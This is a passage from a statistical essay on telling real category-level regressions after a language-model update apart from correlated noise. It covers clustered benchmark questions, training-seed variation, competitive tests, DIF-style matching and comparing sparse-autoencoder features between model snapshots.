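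The number of clusters limits how far an evaluator can trust the result. Qiu studied this with GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each school maths problem into a template and generates variants by changing names and numbers. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. Intervals from resampling whole templates had nearly the right coverage with 50 templates (97%), but not with ten (85%). Adding variants hardly helps, since at the correlation Qiu measured, 0.74, going from five to ten problems per template reduces the standard deviation by about 2%. These figures again concern the scores of single models, but if paired differences are also correlated within records, the hospital gains more from new patient records than from new questions about the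 old ones.

Many benchmarks do not record which questions have a common source. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) infers clusters from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each prompt. It finds that widely used benchmarks contain fewer independent items than questions. Inferring clusters from embeddings is a reasonable fallback, but similarly worded questions may not change together after an update, and questions that look different may depend on the same fact.

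When a category has too few clusters, the evaluator can estimate the correlation from earlier results. Qiu estimated the correlation within repositories from ten earlier submissions to SWE-bench Verified and used it to widen the intervals of 119 others. Coverage rose to 94–95%, even when all 40 tasks came from one repository, where resampling had failed completely. Using three earlier submissions worked nearly as well as using ten. To test an update this way, the evaluator would need paired differences between previous versions.

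Borrowing a typical correlation works for a typical model, but not for every model. Qiu found correlations from 0.007 to 0.073 across the middle 90% of submissions, and the correlations for Kotawala's pairs range from about zero to 0.036. An evaluator who borrows the typical value could greatly understate the error for an unusual update, and unusual updates probably need checking most.

This problem may be smaller for closely related checkpoints. Wang compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified that started from the same checkpoint, and found that the noise from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the noise from variation between repeated answers, both measured as standard errors. Averaging more answers per question reduces the answer noise as far as the budget allows, so comparisons between close versions could become several times more precise. However, Wang did not adjust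 for clusters, so the noise from the choice of questions may be larger than this estimate.

### The recipe that produced them

Developers often want to test the third claim, that a change to the training data or method was a mistake. Two runs of the same recipe produce different models because a random seed sets the starting values of some weights and the order of the training data. If the difference between runs affects a whole category at once, it acts as the shared noise *u*.

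Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) observed this by category in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They fine-tuned a model with about 35 billion parameters three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. They then tested the three models on the same questions, always taking the most likely answer.

| Seed | Overall score | Logic score | Responses without the requested answer line |
|---|---|---|---|
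| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

If seed 42 had produced the old model and seed 43 the new one, the evaluator would have seen logic fall by 20.6 points. If the overall score is a plain average of the three categories, the other two, maths and commonsense, fell by only about one point on average. With a few hundred logic questions, a test that assumes independence would almost certainly reject both the self-contained and the competitive null, even though only the seed had changed and the recipe was the same.

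The individual answers show how so many questions can move together. The logic questions could be answered "true", "false" or "unknown". In one case, changing the seed lowered the model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "true" from 84.7% to 17.3%, while its accuracy on the other two kinds stayed the same. The model had become more inclined to answer "unknown". A tendency like this affects every question whose correct answer is "true", so those questions provide very little independent information about the recipe.

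Whether the fall in logic is a shift or correlated noise depends on the claim. The model from seed 43 really is worse at this logic test, and having it answer the items again would confirm that. But it would be wrong to blame the recipe, because two of the three runs did not have the problem. The 20.6-point fall is part of βᵢ under the first claim and part of *u* under the third.

Three runs are too few to measure training noise well. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that the overall score has a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. If 4.4 is correct, they calculate that they would need about 11 training runs per recipe for a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They did not have the resources for either. By comparison, they put the usual margin of error from the choice of 1,000 questions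 at 3.4 points.

Other studies have found less variation between runs, and the amount depends on the fine-tuning method. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, for two methods. Three runs of one scored between 52.0% and 52.2%, while four runs of the other scored between 66.5% and 69.9%. In *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026), scores from a common fine-tuning method applied to a small model had a standard deviation of 0.9 to 1.6 points over three seeds on four datasets. The variation in the Greek result may therefore be unusually large, but even a standard deviation of 1.5 points is large relative to a 3-point fall.

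Results also vary when a model is trained from scratch with a different seed, more on some tests than on others. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compares eight training runs of 1.3-billion-parameter models and finds that accuracy varies greatly even when the training data arrive in the same order, although HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, is relatively stable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) measures the effect of first training a model on artificial data, using three pairs of runs with 3 billion parameters. Within each category of practical tasks, the effect had the same direction in all three pairs, but on BLiMP, a test of grammar, it ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

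Wang gives the most direct evidence that training noise is correlated across questions. Wang tested pairs of models that differed only in their training seed, using a standard error that treats questions as independent. If that assumption held and the seeds made no real difference, about 5% of pairs should have p-values below 5%. The share was higher on NQ, a question-answering benchmark, and lower on HellaSwag. Wang notes that the assumption can fail because all the questions share one training run, even though each question gets its own random choices when a model answers.

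### Data that would separate shift from correlation

The replicates missing for the third claim are training runs. A developer could train four models with the old recipe and four with the new one, then average each model's medical scores. Because each model gives one average, correlation between medical questions is included in the variation between models, and an ordinary t-test on the eight averages is valid without an estimate of that correlation. The eight models also leave six residuals per question, as many as CAMERA has with four patients and four controls. The old and new labels can also be shuffled among the models. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight as new, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2.9%.

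A test with eight models would detect a shift of about 3 points in medicine 80% of the time if the standard deviation between runs were 1.3 points. The three logic scores in the Greek experiment have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and with that much noise the smallest shift it could reliably detect would be about 27 points. Developers therefore need to know how noisy a category is before they can say how many runs they need.

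When the update is a short fine-tune of an existing model, the developer can save money by repeating only the fine-tune. As a control, the developer can run sham updates, which train the old model in the same way but leave out the suspected cause, such as a new batch of data. Several sham updates with different seeds would show how much the medical score changes without it. If the real updates consistently lower the score by more than the sham updates do, correlation between questions cannot explain the difference.

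Retraining a large model several times may be too expensive. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes instead using the variation between the last few checkpoints of one training run. Those checkpoints share the same starting weights and most of the same training data, so they could all have the same fault. If the low logic score from seed 43 had appeared early in training, all the late checkpoints would probably have had it, and the variation between them would have been small despite the fault. Checkpoint noise is therefore better treated as a lower limit on training noise.

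Published scores for whole benchmarks cannot show how common correlated training noise is. Researchers who already train with several seeds could release each run's result on every question. Anyone could then calculate how strongly medical questions vary together from run to run, and whether they vary with the rest of the benchmark. Outside evaluators such as the hospital cannot rerun the training, so without such data they can test the first two claims but not the third.

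## When the rest of a benchmark is not a fair standard

When an engineer compares medicine with the other questions, the average for those other questions is one of the two averages being compared, so its noise matters as much as medicine's. It also sets the standard for a normal change. Biologists can usually trust the genes outside the set they are testing for both purposes, because an array covers nearly every gene and normalisation puts all the arrays on a common scale, but evaluators have less reason to trust the rest of a benchmark.

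### The noise in the gap

CAMERA treats the complement's average as almost free of noise. Without that assumption, an evaluator has to calculate the variance of the gap (the group's average minus the complement's). The group has *m* questions, the complement has *M*, and the unit of noise is the standard deviation of a single question's paired difference.

As before, ρ_G, ρ_C and ρ_GC are the average correlations within the group, within the complement and between the two. The variance of the gap is the sum of the two averages' variances minus twice their covariance. That covariance is the average over all *m* × *M* pairs with one question from each side, which is ρ_GC. Collecting the terms gives

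Var(gap) = (1 − ρ_G)/*m* + (1 − ρ_C)/*M* + (ρ_G + ρ_C − 2ρ_GC).

Adding questions shrinks the terms divided by *m* and *M* but not the last bracket, which is the noise the two sides don't share. The table applies the formula to a comparison of 100 questions with 900. The last column shows how often a two-sided test that assumes independence would reject a true competitive null at a nominal 5% level.

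| Within the group | Within the complement | Between them | Standard error of the gap | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.105 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.103 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.246 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.332 | 53% |

If every pair of questions has a correlation of 0.05, the shared noise moves both averages equally and cancels, so the naive test is almost exactly right. If only the medical questions are correlated with each other, that noise does not cancel, and the standard error more than doubles, from 0.103 to 0.246. With Miller's variance of 1/9 for a paired difference, these standard errors are about 3.4 and 8.2 percentage points. Even with unlimited questions on both sides, the larger one would only fall to 7.5 points.

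The standard error also depends on how varied the complement is. If the 900 questions come from nine unrelated categories, each with an internal correlation of 0.05, the categories' errors largely cancel and the standard error is 0.257, barely more than with no correlation in the complement. It reaches 0.332 only when all 900 questions form a single correlated block, as they might if a suite pairs a small medical test with one large coding test.

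Wu and Smyth could rely on normalisation to keep the average correlation across an array close to zero. An evaluator could imitate this by subtracting the benchmark's average change from each question's change. The 1,000 adjusted differences would then always add up to zero, which forces their average correlation to about −0.001. But the subtraction also turns any test of the adjusted differences for medicine into a competitive test, because with 100 medical questions out of 1,000, their average is exactly 0.9 times the gap between medicine and the other questions. Biologists accept this because they usually attribute it to the equipment when one whole array looks brighter than another. When scores fall across a whole benchmark, however, the model may really have become worse, and normalisation would remove the evidence of that decline.

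### A zero-sum comparison

Goeman and Bühlmann call competitive testing a "zero-sum game", a phrase they borrow from Allison and colleagues. In a benchmark with ten categories of 100 questions, the differences between each category's change and the average change always add up to zero. Unless all ten change equally, at least one category will do better than average, even if every category's score falls. Here are four invented updates, with changes in percentage points.

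| Update | Medicine | Average of the other nine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything falls equally | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| The others fall further | −3 | −5 | +2 |
| The others improve | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Only coding improves, by 10 points | 0 | +1.1 | −1.1 |

A hospital that saw only the gaps would accept both updates that lowered the medicine score by 3 points and object to both that didn't change it. When only coding improves, each of the nine unchanged categories shows the same gap of −1.1 points, and a competitive test on a large enough benchmark would flag all nine.

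None of these results would be a false positive, because the competitive null is false whenever the true gap is not zero. But a gap does not by itself show a regression. If developers used the gap as a condition for release, they could pass by making the model worse on the rest of the benchmark.

### What else the benchmark contains

Machine-learning researchers were testing part of a data set against the remainder well before the current interest in benchmark statistics. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presents Slice Finder, a tool that searches for slices, or sets of examples with common features, on which a model does badly. All the men in a census would be one slice. Slice Finder compares the model's average loss, a measure of error, on the slice with its average loss on the "counterpart", which is every other example. It applies Welch's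 t-test, a version of the t-test for samples of unequal size and variance, and also requires the gap to be large relative to the spread of individual losses. The null hypothesis is that the loss on the slice is no higher than on the counterpart, which is a competitive null, although the paper does not use that term.

Chung and colleagues add that a developer can compare two models by using the new model's loss minus the old one's. This makes Slice Finder a competitive test on paired differences, which is very close to what the engineer needs, but they mention it only as a simple extension before returning to single models. Slice Finder uses a one-sided Welch's test, which detects only a higher loss on the slice and assumes that examples are independent. If the 100 examples in a slice had a correlation of 0.05 and the other 900 were independent, the test would reject about 24% of the time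 at a nominal 5% level when the true losses were equal. Slice Finder also searches for its slices instead of starting from a named group, so it has to control the false discoveries that come from testing many of them.

One of their examples shows how much a result can depend on the counterpart. The model predicts whether people in census data earn more than $50,000.

| Slice | Average loss | Effect size |
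|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Women | 0.22 | −0.29 |
| People in professional occupations | 0.45 | 0.18 |

The model does worse on professionals than on men, yet professionals have the smaller effect size because each slice is compared with its counterpart, the rest of the data. Men are compared with women, on whom the model does very well, while professionals are compared with everyone else, including many men. The slice sizes imply an average loss of about 0.33 on non-professionals. Chung and colleagues warn that if the loss is unacceptable on both a slice and its counterpart, the model is probably bad overall.

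The contents of a benchmark are more arbitrary than those of a census. In the benchmark with 200 medical questions, the average score fell by 3 points on the medical questions and by 2.5 points on the other 1,800, a gap of half a point. If the developers add 1,800 coding questions on which the new model gained 3 points, the average change on the non-medical questions becomes a gain of 0.25 points. The gap grows to 3.25 points, although no answer to a medical question has changed.

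Related questions outside the group have the opposite effect. Suppose the average score falls by 3 points on medicine and on 600 biology and nursing questions that carry other labels, but does not change on the remaining 1,200 questions. The complement's average falls by 1 point, so the gap is only 2 points, which understates the damage to medical knowledge by a third.

Categories can also overlap. Suppose half the medical questions and a tenth of the others require several steps of calculation. If an update lowers performance on multi-step questions by 6 points in every subject and changes nothing else, medicine falls by 3 points and the rest by 0.6. A competitive test with enough questions would then flag medicine as having shifted. An engineer who compared multi-step medical questions with other multi-step questions, and simple ones with simple ones, would find no gap.

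Naming both the group and its complement before seeing the results prevents anyone from choosing the comparison that gives the answer they prefer, but the comparison may still be a poor one.

### Percentage points or log-odds

Suppose an update raises the group from 50% to 60% and the complement from 90% to 95%. Which improved more?

| Measure of improvement | Group | Complement |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 10 | 5 |
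| Share of errors removed | 20% | 50% |
| Increase in log-odds | 0.41 | 0.75 |

The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. The group's odds go from 1 to 1.5 and the complement's from 9 to 19. The group improves more than the complement in percentage points but less in log-odds, so with enough data the engineer could reject the competitive null in either direction by choosing the scale.

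A ceiling causes much of the disagreement. A category that starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points, so any group that gains more than 10 is certain to beat it. The ceiling also distorts falls, as the simplest model in item response theory illustrates. Educational testers use this theory to separate a test-taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In the model, the log-odds of a right answer equal ability minus difficulty. If an update lowers a model's ability by 0.5 on every question, a question with a 50% chance of a right answer drops to 38%, while one with a 90% chance drops only to 85%. A group of questions that start at 50% would therefore drop about twice as many percentage points as the rest of the benchmark if the rest starts at 90%, even though ability fell equally on both.

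The right scale depends on the use. For a hospital that counts wrong answers, ten fewer per hundred is better than five fewer. An engineer who suspects a uniform loss of ability has more reason to use log-odds, but log-odds are hard to calculate for individual questions. If a model always gives the same answer to a question, its chance of being right is 0 or 1, and the log-odds of both are infinite. The log-odds of a whole category's score avoid this problem but mix questions of different difficulty.

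The choice of scale affects the competitive null but not the self-contained null. A question that has not changed in percentage points has not changed in log-odds either, but changes that are equal on one scale are generally unequal on the other unless the questions started from the same level. Biologists also have to choose a scale, and their firm convention is to measure changes in the logarithm of gene activity.

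### Matching, as educational testers do it

These examples count against using everything else as the standard, but a defender of competitive tests can reply that the test should compare like with like. Educational testers have done this for decades. To check whether a question is unfair to people who are still learning English, for example, they compare learners with native speakers who did equally well on the other questions, rather than comparing the groups' average scores, because the groups may differ in the ability that the test is meant to measure. If learners still do worse than the matched native speakers, the question shows differential item functioning, or DIF.

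Shealy and Stout (1991), in *A Procedure to Detect Item Bias Present Simultaneously in Several Items*, extended the idea from single questions to sets. In a maths test, each word problem might disadvantage learners too slightly to detect, while all the word problems together have a substantial effect. Biologists test sets of genes for the same reason. The procedure, now known as SIBTEST, works as follows.

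1. Divide the test into the suspect questions and the matching questions, which should depend only on mathematical ability.
2. Sort the test-takers by the number *k* of matching questions they got right.
3. For each *k*, subtract the learners' average score on the suspect questions from the native speakers' average.
4. Average these differences, weighting each by *p*ₖ, the share of all test-takers with that score: D = Σ *p*ₖ(Ȳₖ for native speakers − Ȳₖ for learners).
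5. Divide D by its standard error and compare the result with a normal distribution.

The procedure also needs a correction, because a test score is a noisy measure of ability. Suppose native speakers average 28 out of 40 on the matching questions and learners average 22, and that 80% of the variance in scores reflects real ability. A native speaker who scores 25 was probably unlucky, and their expected true score is 28 + 0.8 × (25 − 28) = 25.6. A learner who scores 25 was probably lucky, and their expected true score is 24.4. Without a correction, the native speaker's extra 1.2 points of ability would look like bias in the suspect questions. SIBTEST estimates how fast scores on the suspect questions rise with the true score, then uses that slope to adjust both groups' averages on those questions to a true score of 25, the midpoint.

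SIBTEST handles correlation well because its sampling unit is the test-taker. Each person contributes one total for the suspect questions, so the variation between people with the same *k* already reflects any correlation between their answers to those questions. Matching also eases the problem of scale, because if native speakers are more likely than others with the same *k* to answer a question correctly, their chance is higher in both percentage points and log-odds.

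Shealy and Stout ran 84 simulations with 1,000 to 3,000 people in each population. The false-positive rate stayed reasonably close to 5%, even when the populations' average abilities differed by a full standard deviation. But each simulation had only 100 trials, so each estimated rate could easily be off by 4 percentage points.

In *Item-Bundle DIF Hypothesis-Testing*, Douglas, Roussos and Stout (1996) apply SIBTEST to bundles, which are sets of questions chosen on some organising principle. When SIBTEST confirms that the questions in a bundle add up to a larger difference, they call it differential bundle functioning. In gene set testing terms, the bundle is the group and the matching questions are a carefully chosen complement. Douglas and colleagues also distinguish benign from adverse differences, which they say statistics alone can't tell apart. If learners do worse on a geometry bundle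 because they have studied less geometry, a maths test arguably should show it.

*Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* describes crossing SIBTEST, a later variant for questions that favour one population at low ability and the other at high ability. Such differences could cancel in D, much as rises and falls cancel in a group's average.

### When the matching questions have shifted too

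SIBTEST requires sound matching questions. Shealy and Stout call the problem of identifying them "extremely difficult to frame philosophically" and leave it to expert opinion or to evidence that comes at least partly from outside the test. Their simulations don't show what happens when the matching questions are unsound, because every simulated matching question depended only on the intended ability.

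Suppose we test many models before and after the same kind of update, with the updated models in place of the learners. If the update makes every question harder for them by the same amount, their matching scores fall too, so SIBTEST compares them with weaker old models and detects no problem with the medical questions. Testers would consider this correct, since they treat a general difference in ability as real and not as bias. That result is reasonable for the engineer, but it doesn't warn the hospital that the updated models are worse at medicine.

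Suppose the update damages only performance on the matching questions, perhaps because they are multiple-choice and the new models format their answers badly. An updated model is again paired with weaker old models. Its medical knowledge is intact, so it beats them on medicine, and the test shows an improvement that did not happen. Matching removes differences in ability, but the comparison is still zero-sum, because a loss on the matching questions appears as a gain on medicine.

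Testers try to remove shifted questions from the matching set by purification. They start with all the questions, discard those that seem to have shifted, match again on the remainder and repeat. This can work if most questions did not shift. If 600 of 900 matching questions fell by the same amount, purification could keep those 600 as the stable set and make the 300 unchanged questions appear to have improved. Testers cannot tell from the scores alone which set is right. In education, an expert can sometimes argue that a question requires no advanced English. It is harder to argue that an update could not have affected a question, because training can change any of a model's weights and the model uses those weights for every answer.

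### Matched comparisons of language models

Researchers have recently begun to apply these methods to language models, mostly testing one question at a time. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* compares human learners with six chatbots. Two larger studies use many models as the test-takers.

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), Dhar, Peng and Søgaard ask whether translation changes how hard a question is. They gave 102 models the same 250 maths problems in 11 languages, and ran a similar experiment with 103 models on a translated general-knowledge test. Some maths problems kept almost the same difficulty rank in every language, with a standard deviation of 2.8 places, while the least stable had a standard deviation of 91.8.

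To test single questions, Dhar and colleagues first have to put English and the other language on a common scale of difficulty. They set this scale using the quarter of the questions whose rank varied least between languages, called anchors, and then look for further shifts in the rest. They conclude that the instability comes from particular questions and not from whole languages. But a translation that makes every question equally harder leaves all the ranks unchanged, and matching on the anchors removes the added difficulty from the comparison. Their test can show that some questions shifted more than the anchors did, though it was not designed to show whether the anchors shifted too.

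*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence that the choice of questions can decide a close comparison. Zheng and Yang used thousands of models' answers to five benchmarks to estimate how much each question favoured one family of models, such as Llama or Qwen, after adjusting for capability. They purified the matching questions in three rounds. Then they kept the half of the questions that favoured families least, preserving the original balance of subjects and difficulty, and scored the models again. They selected the questions using models from half of the owners and scored the models from the other half, so that they did not select and test on the same data.

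The overall rankings hardly changed. The table shows what happened to pairs of models from different families whose full scores had been within 1 point of each other.

| Benchmark | Pairs that swapped places | Swaps with a random half of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

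In four of the five benchmarks, changing the questions reversed far more close comparisons than shortening the test did. The random halves had the same balance of subjects and difficulty, so neither can explain the extra reversals. Zheng and Yang also had two language models label 250 pairs of similar questions, where one question in each pair strongly favoured some family and the other did not. None of the ten yes-or-no content labels reliably separated the two kinds of question. This is discouraging for an engineer who plans to match medical questions with others of the same format and difficulty, because questions may move together for reasons not reflected in any visible label.

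The adjustment for capability is also uncertain. When Zheng and Yang replaced their statistical model with a more direct one, the excess of swaps in the four benchmarks fell from 17–29 points to 8–23 points. They say that either model may leave some differences in capability, and that the questions they kept are not a better test than the full benchmark.

None of these studies tests a named bundle before and after a model update. A Stanford course project by Keao Xu, which Zheng and Yang cite, comes closer by examining whether question difficulty stays stable across model generations.

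### Matching questions when there are only two models

SIBTEST needs many test-takers, but an evaluator with one old and one new model has only two. The evaluator can match questions instead of test-takers. This would mean grouping all the questions into bands by how often the old model gets them right, comparing medical questions with others in the same band, and averaging the gaps, with each band weighted by its share of the medical questions. In the example where the group starts at 50% and the complement at 90%, this would compare the group only with other questions that start near 50%, so the two scales would mostly agree on which side gained more.

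Matching makes the comparison somewhat less precise. If only 90 of the 900 other questions are about as hard as the 100 medical ones, the standard error, assuming independent questions, rises from 0.105 to 0.145. Matching also does not correct for a shift that affects the matched questions.

SIBTEST's correction addresses a worse danger. Suppose an update changes nothing, so both versions have a 50% chance of answering each medical question correctly and a 90% chance for every other question. The evaluator asks each question once before the update and once after, and matches questions by whether the old model got them right.

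| Old model's answer | Apparent change in medicine | Apparent change in the other questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | −50 | −10 | −40 |
| Wrong | +50 | +90 | −40 |

The model seems to have done 40 points worse on medical questions than on comparable ones, although nothing changed and an unmatched comparison would have shown a gap of about zero. The questions are not really comparable, because the old model's correct answers to medical questions were often lucky guesses, while its correct answers to other questions were usually reliable.

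The evaluator can avoid the false gap by sorting the questions with one set of answers from the old model and measuring the change with another. Sorting by a single answer per question would still put hard medical questions in the same band as easy ones, so the matching needs several answers to each question. Earlier models' results on the same questions could also be used for sorting, if the same questions were hard for those models.

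## Whether either null fits groups of model features

Developers can also compare two versions of a model from the inside, by checking whether the features for a concept such as deception have become more active. For each token (a word or part of a word), a sparse autoencoder takes the model's activations x, a list of D numbers, and converts them into a list z of M numbers, where M can be larger than D. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a common version of the calculation:

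z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b until the reconstruction x̂ is close to x. Each column of W_dec is a feature, and the M columns form the dictionary. The matching entry in z shows how active a feature is. To name a feature, researchers usually show a language model texts on which the feature is strongly active and texts on which it is weakly active, and ask what the first set has in common.

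Suppose an evaluator compares two snapshots, or saved versions, of a model by running the same prompts through both. Researchers call such comparisons model diffing. For each prompt, she averages each feature's value over the tokens and subtracts the earlier snapshot's average from the later one's. The resulting table has one change per feature and prompt, just as a microarray table has one measurement per gene and subject.

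The comparison is simplest when one dictionary serves both snapshots. *Med-SegLens* (2026), which compares models that analyse medical images, trains a separate dictionary for each model, so researchers must decide which features correspond. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) points out that this requires choosing what to compare, such as the features' directions, their activation patterns or their effects on the output. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that, even for the same model, only some features reappear when researchers retrain the dictionary with another random seed. An apparent change in the model may therefore be only a difference between dictionaries. A single dictionary trained on one snapshot avoids this problem but can miss a concept that only the other snapshot represents. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tries to solve both problems by jointly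 learning shared features and features specific to the updated model.

### Prompts as subjects

A model feature has a value on every prompt, just as a gene has a value in every subject, so an evaluator can see whether two features tend to change on the same prompts. A benchmark question has only its own score, so an evaluator cannot tell from one run before an update and one after which questions move together by chance. With 500 independent prompts, subtracting each feature's average change leaves 499 degrees of freedom for estimating the correlations between features. By Wu and Smyth's formula, the estimated variance inflation factor then has a standard deviation of about 6% of its true value, compared with 58% in an experiment with four patients and four controls.

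The evaluator can do without the estimate. For a group of 40 features, she averages the 40 changes on each prompt and applies an ordinary t-test to the 500 averages. The spread of those averages already reflects any correlation between the features. She can also avoid assuming a normal distribution. For each prompt, she tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, swaps the labels "before" and "after" for all 40 features at once. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the average change gets by chance, provided that chance changes are equally likely in either direction.

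The same approach works for the competitive null. On each prompt, the evaluator subtracts the complement's average change from the group's, then tests the 500 gaps. The spread of these gaps already reflects every term in the variance formula for a gap, so she doesn't need CAMERA's assumption that the complement is nearly noise-free.

These tests require independent prompts. If the 500 prompts came from 20 templates, the safe choice is to average within each template and treat the 20 averages as the sample. Treating individual tokens as the sample would be worse than using all 500 prompts, because tokens in the same prompt share a context.

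More prompts also reveal nothing about other training runs. Even a tiny p-value concerns these two snapshots, not the recipe that produced them.

Further training probably changes nearly every active feature at least slightly, so the self-contained null is almost certainly false. Evaluators can easily run many prompts, so self-contained tests may again reject it for almost every group. With 500 prompts, an evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a shift one eighth as large as the standard deviation of the change across prompts. With 50,000 prompts, she has the same chance of detecting a shift one eightieth as large as that standard deviation. The result then depends mostly on how many prompts she runs. She would learn more by testing whether the shift exceeds a minimum size that she sets in advance.

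### What the rest of the dictionary contains

Unlike the genes in a genome, the features in a dictionary depend on a size that researchers choose. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a wider dictionary supplies more candidate directions but does not establish that they are the trained model's features.

Most of these features are inactive most of the time. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) shows that if a TopK dictionary allows K active features on each of N examples, there are at most N × K activations, however many features the dictionary has. With 100 active features per token and a million in the dictionary, the average feature fires on at most 0.01% of tokens. *ContextBench* (2025), which collects features for testing, discards those that fire less than 0.001% of the time. In 500 prompts of 200 tokens each, a feature at that limit would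 fire once on average and would have a 37% chance of never firing.

These silent features pull the complement's average towards zero. Suppose an update raises the average activation of all 50 features in a group by 0.02, and raises 20,000 other features by the same amount, while the remaining 979,950 features never fire on these prompts. The complement's average rises by only 0.0004, which leaves a gap of 0.0196. In a competitive test, 98% of a rise shared by every feature that fires would therefore count as specific to the group. With so many zeros in the complement, the competitive test is almost the same as the self-contained one.

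Silent features also make correlations harder to estimate. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that many features never fired on its 99 reference prompts, which made summaries of the correlations between features unreliable. A feature that fires on only three of 500 prompts provides little information about its typical change, regardless of the nominal degrees of freedom.

Even after silent features are left out, it is still unclear what the complement should contain, because the number of features per concept depends on the dictionary. Larger dictionaries tend to split one broad feature into several narrow ones. Suppose an update makes features for computer code 10% more active and leaves features for law unchanged. In a small dictionary with one feature for each, the average rise is 5%. In a larger one with nine code features and one law feature, it is 9%. A group that rose by 7% would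 be above the complement's average in the small dictionary and below it in the large one, although the model is the same.

A related problem, absorption, can affect the group itself. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes a "math" feature that does not fire on algebra because a more specific "algebra" feature fires instead. A group that includes only the general feature may appear to weaken simply because the model has started to use the specific one more.

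Removing poor features changes the standard again. Tian, Tian and Hu kept a feature only if they could find 15 examples of it in 2 million tokens and it still fired on at least 90% of those examples after they were shortened. These reasonable rules excluded 35% of features on average in dictionaries of 4,000 to 65,000 entries. In another family of dictionaries, they excluded 51% of features at 65,000 entries and 79% at one million.

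TopK creates a further problem because it allows only a fixed number of active features per token. If K is 100 and a group goes from two active features per token to three, the number of other active features must fall from 98 to 97. Spread over a million features, that loss is negligible, but it can matter among the features that compete for places on the same tokens. Unlike the zero-sum problem in benchmarks, this one can affect self-contained tests as well as competitive ones. If post-training makes ten formatting features strongly active on every token, they displace the ten weakest of the features that were active before. A group of weak features would then fall to zero even if the model represents their concepts as strongly as before.

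An evaluator can check for this by reading the feature values before the TopK step, or by using a dictionary whose training penalises activity without fixing the number of active features. BatchTopK, the method in *Med-SegLens*, instead fixes the total number of active features across a batch of inputs. If the evaluator keeps that rule during testing, the features active on one prompt depend on the other prompts in its batch, so the prompts are no longer independent.

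### Comparing with matched features

A natural remedy is to compare the group with other features that are about equally active. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* defines two suitable quantities. The firing rate of feature *i* is the share of tokens on which it is active, and its size is its average value on those tokens:

ωᵢ = (number of tokens with zᵢ > 0) / (number of tokens)

μᵢ = (sum of zᵢ over all tokens) / (number of tokens with zᵢ > 0)

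With these, the evaluator could build a matched comparison as follows.

1. Measure ω and μ for every feature in the old snapshot, on prompts set aside for this purpose.
2. For each feature in the group, pick at random an outside feature with a similar ω and μ.
3. On fresh prompts, subtract the matched features' average change from the group's, and apply a t-test to the gaps.
4. Repeat the random picks many times to see how often a matched group changes as much as the real one.

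Sorting benchmark questions by the same answers used to measure change creates a false gap. Evaluators can prevent this by using separate prompts for matching and testing. The measurements used for matching should come from the old snapshot, because matching on the new one would remove part of the shift.

The last step shows whether the group is unusual by comparing it with random groups, much as Venet and colleagues did with gene sets. The share of random groups that change as much is not a valid p-value, because it ignores the correlation within the real group. The t-test on prompts accounts for that correlation.

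Matching solves the problem of silent features, but close matches can be hard to find. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tried to match each feature in one quarter of a dictionary with a feature from the other three quarters that fired about as often. The table shows how many features had a match at each permitted difference in firing-rate rank.

| Largest permitted difference in rank | Features with a partner | Remaining difference in firing rate, in standard deviations |
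|---|---|---|
| No matching | – | 0.715 |
| 20 percentile points | 86% | 0.165 |
| 10 percentile points | 70% | 0.080 |
| 5 percentile points | 55% | 0.034 |

The strictest rule drops nearly half the features, so the comparison covers only the rest of the group. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* also warns that features with equal firing rates may respond to different things. A group of evaluation-related features might be matched with punctuation features. If post-training changed all features that respond to meaning more than those that respond to punctuation, the group would stand out for a reason unrelated to evaluation.

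The choice of what to match on can reverse a result. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026) studies a model of brain recordings. Removing alpha waves, a common brain rhythm, from the recordings had 7.33 times the effect of a sham edit on how often features fired. After the researchers matched the two edits on how much they distorted the signal, the average ratio was 1.42. When they instead divided each unmatched effect by the amount of energy removed from the signal's spectrum, the ratio was 0.28, so the sham edit appeared to have the larger effect. The researchers matched edits, but an evaluator who matches features faces the same choice.

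### Groups chosen because they moved

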